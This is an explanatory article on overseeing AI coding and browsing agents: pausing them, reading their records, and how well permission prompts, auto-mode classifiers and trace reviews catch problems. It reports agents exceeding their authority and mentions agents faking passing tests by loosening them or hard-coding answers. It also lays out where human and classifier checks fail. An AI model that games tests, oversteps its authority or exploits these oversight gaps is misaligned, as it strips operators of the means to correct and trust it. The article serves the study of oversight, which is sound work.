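# What a human operator can learn by pausing an AI agent mid-task

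## What is left to look at when an agent is paused

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes some text, which may include a request to use a tool such as a command line, a file editor or a web search. The software carries out the request and passes the result back to the model, which writes again. People use agents for programming, research and data analysis, and a single task can take from a few seconds to several days. The person supervising a running agent, its operator, may be a user, a developer or an employee of an AI lab. Agent products commonly let the operator pause the agent mid-task, look at what it has done so far, and then resume it, correct it or end the task.

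How much an operator learns by pausing an agent depends first on what exists at that moment. This is easiest to see by following one small task through the agent's loop.

### One task, step by step

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic. The worked example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* starts with the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file holds a program's login code, and the tests are short programs that check whether that code works as it should.

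Before the model does anything, the harness assembles its context, which is the text the model receives. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, and it also runs the tools and stores the history. At the start, the context contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the operator's prompt. The model receives this text as tokens (fragments of words, each with a number) and produces new tokens one at a time. It may first write out its reasoning in a scratchpad. It then writes a tool call, here a request to run the command `npm test`.

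At this point the tool call is still only text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows one from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It is a short structured record with the name of a tool and the command to run. Nothing happens on the machine until the harness acts on it. In the auth.ts example, the harness runs the tests, three of them fail, and the harness adds the output to the context. The model then issues a call to read auth.ts and the test file. Next it edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it writes a message reporting that it has fixed the bug. The loop ends because this message contains no tool call.

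Anthropic counts four "turns" in this example, one for each time the model writes. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the agent's reply, so the whole example would be one turn. Calling each round trip a "step" and keeping "turn" for Bolin's longer unit would be clearest.

Each step begins with a fresh request to the model. Bolin explains that Codex sends the entire conversation every time, so OpenAI's servers can treat each request as if it were the first. Anthropic describes its main interface for developers as stateless in the same sense, although a beta feature can hold a conversation on the server until five minutes after the last request. The model computes nothing between steps, so an operator who pauses an agent can find only stored text, stored numbers and any changes the agent has already made in the world.

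Pausing the model may not stop everything it has started. If the agent launched a long job on a remote server or handed part of the work to a second agent, that work can continue while the operator reads.

### Where a pause can fall

An operator can stop the model between two tokens. In Claude Code, pressing Esc once does this and also cancels any running tool call, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The operator can then look at every completed step and a fragment of the interrupted one. If the fragment is half a sentence of reasoning, it may not yet contain the decision the operator wanted to see. If the key interrupts a command, the command may have done only part of its work, and a partial file deletion can be worse than either a complete one or none at all.

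A pause just before a tool call is tidier because the full request exists but has not run yet. Developers can attach a small program, called a hook, that runs at this point and checks or blocks the call. If the hook blocks the call, the harness sends the model a rejection message instead of a result, and the model usually tries another approach or reports that it could not go on. Permission prompts, where a person is asked to approve a single command, also appear at this point. The operator can read the exact command but has to guess its effect.

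After the tool returns, the operator can check its output and any changes it made to the machine instead of guessing at them. The model has not yet responded to either, so this is a convenient time for a correction. In Claude Code, an operator can type a message while tools are running, and the harness delivers it as soon as those calls finish, before the model's next step.

The last place to pause is the end of the turn, when the agent has written its report and handed control back. The record is then as complete as it will get, and the agent has already taken all its actions.

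A developer can pause an agent at finer intervals than this. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger for coding agents built around a four-part cycle of prompt, response, tool call and tool output. A developer can make it stop before and after each query to the model and each use of a tool. A limit on the number of steps is a much coarser control. With a limit of two, the auth.ts agent would have halted before its edit, and an operator would have found three failing tests, two files read, and no change to the code.

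### The five records

At any of these points, the operator may have up to five records to consult. They differ in who writes them, which affects how far the operator can use each to check the agent.

| Record | Who or what writes it | Who can normally see it | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The harness, out of the operator's messages, the model's text and the tool results | The operator, usually through an interface that shows part of it | What did the agent say and do, and in what order? |
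| Scratchpad | The model | The laboratory that runs the model; customers often get a summary or nothing | What did the model write on the way to its action? |
| Tool log | The harness | Whoever runs the harness | Which actions did the agent take, and what came back? |
| Activations | The model's own computation | Whoever runs the model itself | What does the model represent internally? |
| Checkpoint | The harness | Whoever runs the harness | What would the agent do next? |

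The transcript is the broadest of the five. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a plain text file on the user's computer. A user can in principle read all of it, but most people look at a trace, the version that an interface shows on screen, because the full transcript is so long. Hutter and Pradel cite an earlier measurement in which the average run was between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent; the upper figure is the length of several novels. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an interface for watching long-running agents, describes a "messy transcript" of reasoning, tool calls and file accesses, and points out that studying it takes up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

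The scratchpad may be the record operators most want to read, but it is also the one companies restrict most. No setting in Anthropic's developer interface returns the raw text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers can get a summary written by a different model, and from the Claude 5 generation onwards they see it only if they ask. Customers also receive the full reasoning in encrypted form, because the harness has to return it with the next request so that the model can continue where it stopped. Codex works in much the same way. Bolin's example of a reasoning item consists of a brief summary and a block of encrypted content. In both cases the company keeps the key, so its staff can read the full scratchpad while customers can read at most a summary. Someone who runs an openly downloadable model on their own hardware can read every word.

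Some recent Claude models can write progress updates between tool calls. These are short messages to the person watching about what the model has just found and what comes next. Anthropic says that in one display mode, a summarized progress update looks the same as summarized reasoning. An operator in that mode cannot tell whether the model produced a piece of text while working something out or wrote it for an audience.

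The model does not write the tool log. *AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for building agents in which the software stamps each message with a time and a unique identifier when it is created, and records the parameters, token counts and errors of each call to the model. For the auth.ts task, a log would show the test command running twice, with three failures the first time and none the second, and an edit in between. If the final message claimed a test run that never took place, the log would have no entry for it. The log does not record the agent's reasons, and it covers only what passes through the harness. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the log may hold a single entry for a run that touched hundreds of files.

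Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token, and the model uses them to produce the next token. The harness never receives them. The company's servers temporarily keep some intermediate numbers, called the key-value cache, to avoid processing the whole history again at every step. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, these stay in memory for five minutes or one hour, depending on the setting, and the servers then delete them. Anyone who has both the model and the exact context can still regenerate the activations later, because the same model given the same tokens will compute the same numbers apart from small rounding differences. For a closed model, only the laboratory can do this. Nobody can read the numbers directly, so researchers need special methods to infer what the model represents.

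A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, and it can also copy a conversation into a new session, leaving the original untouched. AgentGUI saves and restores an agent's history and working files together. The other four records describe the past or the present, but an operator can run the agent forward from a checkpoint and see what it does. It is better to do this several times, because the model picks its tokens partly at random and two reruns may diverge. A checkpoint can contain only what the harness controls. Claude Code's snapshots cover changes to files, and Anthropic warns that they cannot cover actions on remote systems such as databases or deployed software.

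Besides reading the records, an operator can look directly at what the agent has changed. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the machine, and that its closing message is little more than a signal that it has finished. The operator can open auth.ts and read it, though this can be difficult because many coding agents work on a private copy and transfer their changes only if they judge the run a success. Hutter and Pradel observe that the user then can't see the intermediate edits and gets either the final version or nothing.

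### When the context is shorter than the transcript

In the auth.ts task, the transcript and the context are nearly the same text. On long tasks they differ more, because harnesses shorten the history before sending it to the model. They do this because a model can only take in a limited number of tokens at once, and because Anthropic's *Compaction overview* says the quality of responses drops as a conversation grows.

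One method is to clear out old material by rule. In the version that Anthropic offers developers, clearing starts by default once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. The server removes the oldest tool results, puts a placeholder where each one was, and keeps the three most recent. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, this happens just before the text reaches the model, and the developer's own copy of the conversation remains complete. An operator reading that copy can therefore see the contents of a file that the model opened an hour ago, even though the model now has only a placeholder for them.

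The other method, compaction, replaces the older history with a summary. In Anthropic's example, an agent reading files for a report has built up a history of more than fifty exchanges and nearly 100,000 tokens. Compaction reduces this to one message of two or three thousand tokens, with headings for the task, the current state, discoveries, next steps and the user's preferences. The agent then continues as if this message were the original conversation. Developers can keep the latest exchanges word for word, but everything older is lost unless the summary includes it. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear, and advises them to put lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness adds to every request.

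Suppose the operator of the auth.ts agent wrote "do not change the tests" in the opening prompt. Sixty steps later, the operator pauses the agent, scrolls to the top and sees the instruction. If the summary left it out, the agent no longer has it, even though the operator can still see it. An edit to the tests would then look like disobedience, but the cause would be the missing instruction. Repeating it may be enough to fix the problem.

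An operator can check Anthropic's summaries because they are ordinary text. OpenAI offers developers a compaction item that is encrypted and, in the company's words, "not intended to be human-interpretable". An operator who finds one in the history knows that the model is working from a condensed version of the past but cannot read that version.

The context can also hold text that the operator never wrote. Claude Code, for instance, inserts reminders during a session, such as a note that a file has changed on disk since the agent last read it. If an agent follows a rule that nobody remembers giving it, the rule may have come from such text.

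### When a pause is informative

Having a record open on the screen does not mean that the operator has learned anything. What counts is whether the operator would have seen something different if something had been wrong. Probability theory has a standard way of expressing this, Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | something wrong) / P(observation | nothing wrong)

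Here P(observation | something wrong) is the probability of making this observation in a session where something has gone wrong, and the other term is the probability of making it in a session where all is well. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of trouble by 10, a ratio of one tenth divides them by 10, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

An invented example shows how much two looks at the same session can differ. Suppose in one of every twenty sessions like the auth.ts one, the agent gets the tests to pass without repairing the login code, either by loosening the tests or by hard-coding the expected answers. Before anyone looks, the odds of trouble are 1 to 19, a probability of 5 percent.

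One operator waits for the end of the turn and reads the closing message, which reports that all the tests pass. If this message appears in 95 percent of bad sessions and 97 percent of good ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.98, and reading it lowers the probability of trouble only from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. Another operator checks the tool log for an edit to the test file. Suppose such an edit occurs in 80 percent of bad sessions and, for legitimate reasons, in 4 percent of good ones. If the edit is there, the ratio is 20 and the probability of trouble rises from 5 percent to 51 percent. If it is absent, the ratio is 0.20 divided by 0.96, about 0.21, and the probability falls to 1.1 percent.

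When an observation works as an alarm, like the edit in this example, the two probabilities are called its hit rate (the share of bad cases that set it off) and its false-alarm rate (the share of good cases that set it off). The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

A pause is theatre if the operator is about equally likely to see the same thing whether or not anything is wrong (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The operator then makes almost the same decision in either case. Even a careful reading of the closing message in the invented example is theatre.

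The observation in the formula is what the operator notices, which can be much less than the record contains. If the second operator only skims the log and catches an edit to the tests one time in four, spotting one is still strong evidence of trouble. But usually nothing stands out, which happens in 80 percent of the bad sessions and 99 percent of the good ones. The ratio for that outcome is 0.81, so the probability of trouble falls from 5 percent to only 4.1, where a careful reading that found no edits would have brought it down to 1.1. Skimming loses most of the reassurance the log could have offered, and the operator has no particular reason to realize this.

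A pause can pass this test and still come too late, so the second test is whether the operator can still change the outcome. In the example of the edit to the tests, an operator who sees the request before the harness carries it out can refuse it, and one who sees it a step later can restore the file from a snapshot. If the agent has since sent the code to a live server and customers have been logging in through it, the log entry still has the same likelihood ratio, but the operator can only limit the damage and prepare better for the next run.

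Moments that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. When the auth.ts agent first asks to run `npm test`, the operator has complete control but almost no evidence, since an honest session and a dishonest one would both begin with that command. By the closing message, all the evidence is available, but the agent's actions have already taken effect. The best moment to pause in this task is probably when the agent asks to edit a file, because the good and bad sessions have started to look different and the harness has not yet changed anything.

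## Approving one command at a time in Claude Code

A permission prompt pauses an agent just before a tool call, close to the point that seemed best in the auth.ts example. Claude Code worked this way by default for most users until August 2026, and the practice is common elsewhere. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) looked at 15 systems in commercial use and found that most request approval for individual commands or calls.

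### What the user sees

Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a request to run `npm test`, the same command as in the auth.ts task. The prompt shows a title ("Bash command", where Bash is the program that executes typed commands), a description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can say yes, say yes and skip the question for later commands that start with `npm test`, say yes and let an automated classifier handle future approvals, or say no. The user can add a note to a plain yes or no. If the user refuses with a note, the agent reads it and keeps working, while a refusal without one normally ends the turn. Commands that only list, read or search files mostly run without a prompt.

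It hardly matters that the user has to guess what `npm test` will do. It matters more with `python3 setup.py`, an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files. That command looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, and in 80 the user had switched to approving everything automatically. The description line may help, but the agent writes it. Anthropic removes such descriptions from what its classifier reads so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command, but a human approver still sees them.

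Developers vary in how carefully they say they read permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, where care should help most. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using the agent.

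### The trial with 1,053 testers

A trial in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured how people respond to these prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment set up by Anthropic, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

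The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, the classifier that can take over approvals in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic counted 800 commands that only the classifier stopped and 6 that only the tester stopped. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
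|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A common proposal is to keep a person as a second check behind the classifier, and the right-hand side of this table shows how much that would have helped. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked, so the commands it missed were also harder for people to catch. Adding every tester's judgment to the classifier's would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

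Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level.

### What an approval is worth

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use; an earlier article from the company put the figure at 93 percent. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign of reflexive clicking, but the rate alone is weak evidence of that. If fewer than 3 commands in 100 deserve a refusal, a perfectly attentive user would also approve more than 97 percent. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex also has a high approval rate, yet it can distinguish acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it approves 99.1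 percent of the real requests it receives and denies 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent oversteps its instructions.

The trial supplies the missing half, since it shows how often people approve a command that they should refuse. That happened in 910 of 1,053 cases, or 86.4 percent. Taking 97 percent as the approval rate for harmless commands, the likelihood ratio of an approval (how much it shifts the odds that something is wrong) is

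0.864 / 0.97 = 0.89

Late in a session the ratio is 0.95 / 0.97, or 0.98. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user's approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous to about 1 in 1,120, or to about 1 in 1,020 late in a session. These pauses therefore come very close to meeting the earlier definition of theatre.

The 97 percent comes from production and the 86.4 percent from the trial, so the calculation mixes two groups doing different work. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts. That rate would barely change the conclusion, because nobody can approve more than 100 percent of harmless commands. The ratio for these testers is therefore at least 0.864 overall and at least about 0.95 late in a session.

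A refusal is more informative, with a ratio of about 0.136 / 0.03, or 4.5, but this falls to 1.7 after 50 prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often as ordinary users do, 3 of the 5 percentage points they still "caught" late in a session may have been refusals they would have made whatever the prompt contained.

### How the classifier compares

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder skip the classifier. For nearly everything else, a second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. A separate probe screens the tool results. The classifier's first stage outputs a single yes-or-no token and is biased towards blocking, so it flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions. The second stage checks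 only the flagged actions, and uses reasoning before making a decision. After this stage, 0.4 percent of harmless actions are still blocked, as measured on 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff.

With this false-block rate and the trial's result, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.110 / 0.996, or 0.11. If we again assume that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 1 in 9,000. This calculation also mixes sources, because the 0.4 percent comes from the earlier version and a different set of commands. But if the true false-block rate were ten times higher, the ratio would rise only to 0.115.

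The false-block rate matters more for interpreting blocks. At 0.4 percent, a dangerous command is about 220 times as likely to be blocked as a harmless one, but dangerous commands are so rare that only 18 percent of blocked commands would be dangerous. At 4 percent, the share would be about 2 percent. This makes it hard to judge the classifier by counting its blocks. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about a tenth of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is doing useful work. It may be, but at a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless tool calls has a one in ten chance of at least one denial.

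The 89 percent also depends on the commands being clearly dangerous. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the earlier version missed 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. A user who types "don't push" gives the classifier a reason to block pushes, but Anthropic's *permission modes* warns that compaction can remove the message, and the restriction with it.

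An outside test was much less favorable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the spring 2026 version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, 32 for each of four tasks. According to besthub.dev's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the agent took 253 actions, 142 of which exceeded its authority. Auto mode stopped 27 of these and missed 115. It also blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate actions. It therefore passed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and 80% of the legitimate ones. That gives a pass a likelihood ratio of about 1.0, which is no better than the human testers' result in Anthropic's trial.

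This is partly because only 160 of the 253 actions went to the classifier, but it still missed 70 percent of the bad ones among those. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context and a newer model, so these numbers probably understate what it can do now. They do show that its advantage is largest when the danger is visible in the command, and much smaller when it has to judge what the user meant to allow. People have not taken the same test, though a user who wrote the ambiguous instruction would at least know what it meant.

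### Why people approve dangerous commands

Approval fatigue usually refers to people answering so many prompts that they stop reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, connects it to older research on automation and argues that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. The paper starts from what Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation in 1983. An automated system takes over the routine work and leaves its operator with the rare cases it cannot handle, but by then the operator is out of practice and has not been following events closely. A developer who has not typed a deployment command in months may no longer notice when one is aimed at the wrong server.

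Skills fade over months, though, and the testers got worse within a session. Complacency can set in faster than skills fade. People check a system less when it has nearly always been right, and up to a point this is sensible, since reading each prompt takes time.

It is also hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. People who monitor a screen for an occasional signal miss more signals as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Rarity itself also makes people miss more. When people search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, they miss a larger share of the weapons if few bags contain one. Searchers who rarely find anything give up on each image sooner and want stronger evidence before raising an alarm. In Anthropic's trial, each tester saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

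Either effect could explain the drop from 17 to 5 percent, and the trial cannot separate them, because a tester who had answered 50 prompts was more tired and had also seen 50 examples suggesting that prompts are harmless. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

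Fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the result, because testers approved 83 percent of the dangerous commands early on, before they had much reason to be tired. They may already have been in the habit of approving commands, not understood these commands, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

People can do better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or refuse 18 actions by a simulated assistant, one at a time. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The participants blocked 59.6 percent of these and approved 94.1 percent of the actions that the task required. The likelihood ratio of an approval was therefore 0.404 / 0.941,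 or 0.43, which is much better than 0.89 but still much worse than the classifier's 0.11.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and included the amount or the recipient. Participants reviewed only 18 actions, more than a third of which were bad. They had also just answered questions about similar situations, which may have put them on their guard. All of these conditions differed from Anthropic's trial, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. Approval also varied widely by action. Only 21 percent of participants approved a public post saying that the user was traveling, but 88 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport, probably because it seemed helpful.

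### Asking less often

If reviewers run out of attention, the obvious remedy is to ask them fewer questions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for the same agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred, and treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource to use where it does the most good. Its results come from a model of a tiring reviewer, not experiments on people, but the arithmetic above also supports asking less often. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier blocks as reliably as Anthropic's figures suggest, nearly a fifth of the blocked commands are dangerous. A person who saw only those commands would face conditions closer to those in Yan's study than to those in the trial.

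Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sends every blocked action to a person. Claude Code resumes prompting the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer denied 7 of those 720. The agent found a safer route in 4 of the 7 cases, and a person had to answer 3 questions.

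Rules written in advance can also reduce the number of prompts, but they seem to do less for safety. A second group in Yan's study set its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about actions that went too far, they approved 67 percent, against 40 percent in the group that approved everything one by one. Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

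By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to supervising agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people only have to judge the results a search engine returns, whereas with an agent they must decide whether to let it act. The Claude Code settings suggest that people are adapting, but mostly by removing the pause for approval.

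Mitchell and colleagues would rather make the pauses more effective. Their proposals include scheduled breaks, rotation between tasks, and "canaries", which are errors that an employer plants to see whether the reviewer notices. Anthropic's swapped prompt was in effect a canary. Regular use of canaries would measure the share of planted errors each reviewer catches, and might also raise it by making dangerous prompts less rare. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data for other purposes.

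They also describe a risk beyond the single session. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later models on it. If people approve dangerous commands almost as often as harmless ones, such training would reward whatever gets approved quickly, including confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

### How far to trust the trial

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the trial to support a change that lets the agent run longer without interruptions. It also chose the commands, and a classifier with a long list of things to block is well suited to catching "clearly dangerous" ones. Other sources support the result only indirectly. Trębacz and colleagues also write that users approve commands they do not fully understand, but OpenAI was introducing its own automated reviewer. Yan and Salerno and colleagues had no such product to promote.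 Their findings make careless approval plausible but do not confirm the figure of 13.6 percent.

The artificial setting is a more serious problem. The testers did not know the code, had nothing of their own to lose, and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. Developers working on their own systems would probably refuse more. But unfamiliarity does not easily explain the decline, since the testers should have come to know the code better during the session. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, or 41 percent, an approval would have a likelihood ratio of 0.61. That would be a worthwhile check, but a far weaker one than the classifier provided on the same commands.

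Anthropic analyzed real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to such analysis. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

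However, users chose their own mode, and they may well have based that choice on how risky the task was. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval is safer. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they would shift if flagging worked differently in the two modes. The gap appears at every severity level, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does not remove either problem. The flagged sessions agree with the trial but add little to it, and settling the question would require randomly assigning real users to a mode.

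None of this shows that a person who reads every command would do badly. When auto mode was new, Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" for anyone already approving each action carefully, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The trial measured what people typically do at a prompt, and few of them seem to stay that careful for long.

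### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code, writes a proposal and waits for approval before it edits anything. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. Anthropic reads this as a sign that people look at plans more critically. They might do so because a plan arrives once per task rather than every few seconds. A plan is also written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. Changing it takes little effort because the agent hasn't edited any code yet.

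Another possible explanation is the design of the dialog. According to Anthropic, the only negative answer is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell the agent what to change. Someone who likes the plan but wants a different file name has to choose the same answer as someone who has found a serious problem. Many of the 39 percent may reflect ordinary editing, or users changing their minds after seeing their request spelled out.

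Neither a high rejection rate nor a high approval rate shows how carefully users review an agent's proposals. If users rejected 39 percent of good plans and 39 percent of dangerous ones, an approval would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and give no evidence that a plan was safe. Anthropic's trial swapped commands, not plans, so the rejection rate for dangerous plans is unknown. A similar trial could measure it by inserting a harmful step into an otherwise reasonable plan.

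Even a plan the user reads carefully covers only what the agent intends at that point. The first option in the dialog approves the plan and starts work in auto mode, so the user may read nothing more until the final message. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. A command like those in the trial may never appear in a plan, because the agent can generate it an hour later, when it hits an unexpected obstacle.

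## Finding errors in an agent's trace and code in the laboratory

A permission prompt shows the user a single command, which the user usually looks at for only a few seconds. People who review an agent's work after it has finished have minutes, the whole trace, and a clear question, which is whether the agent got it right. Many organizations rely on such reviews. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74 percent depended mainly on people to evaluate the results. Two groups of researchers have measured how well people review an agent's work in the laboratory, one with an agent that browses the web and the other with an agent that writes code.

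### Errors that survived a detailed trace

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft interface for supervising an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. One panel shows the trace as text: the task, the agent's plan, a description of each action, and a short summary of each group of actions. The other shows the browser live and keeps screenshots taken at regular intervals. The operator can open a screenshot by clicking an icon beside the matching action. The operator can also edit the plan or take over the browser at any point, and has to approve irreversible actions.

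*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with this system, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online shopping cart, save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file, and calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Participants could change the plan, correct the agent or try again. Even so, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

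The pizza error happened to a participant who had also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The log in the trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The browser view was right next to the text, so looking at the cart would have revealed the error.

In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was visible on the page. In the aquarium task, the most common problem was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people realized this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because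 they happened to be watching then. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

These fractions count wrong results from the person and the agent together, including errors that someone saw but could not fix, so they don't measure how often people detected errors. They also leave out some mistakes, because the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else. A few people had doubts but chose not to pursue them. One trusted a result even after noticing that the agent was not using the official website and remarking that this rather defeated the point.

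Participants mostly wanted to start the agent, do something else and come back, rather than watch it work. A long trace is most tiresome to read after coming back, and nine of the 12 participants complained that the text, screenshots and plans were too long or repetitive.

### A flowchart, citations or a checklist

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways to shorten the trace. They showed participants completed runs and asked whether the agent's answer was correct, with "insufficient information" as a third option. The researchers made each display by hand, so the study tested the designs but not software's ability to produce them.

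The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes connected by arrows. The citation display was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification display left out most of the process. It had a checklist of requirements for the answer, each ticked or unticked, and a separate list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes would not bring guests.

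| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, which is a small difference to draw conclusions from. Each display also had its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. The specification also took the longest.

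One of the flowchart tasks suggests why that display did badly. The agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A flowchart can show the agent opening the reviews for one hike after another, which looks thorough, but it reveals little about whether the agent checked that the reviewers had children. One participant noticed that this check was missing, but had to think of it first because the diagram didn't mark the omission.

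Participants liked that the specification showed what the agent had assumed and what it had been unable to find, but it left out the order of events, and some felt lost without it. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

### A faster review that missed as many errors

For the third study, the researchers put the checklist and the list of assumptions below the full trace and linked them to it. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the passage and screenshot that supported it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the plain trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five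 minutes per answer, could use the web freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With the new interface, participants were faster when they correctly identified a wrong answer (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). They were also considerably more confident when they mistook a wrong answer for a right one (g = 0.85).

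The published averages are precise enough to work out the number of judgments behind them:

| | Plain trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
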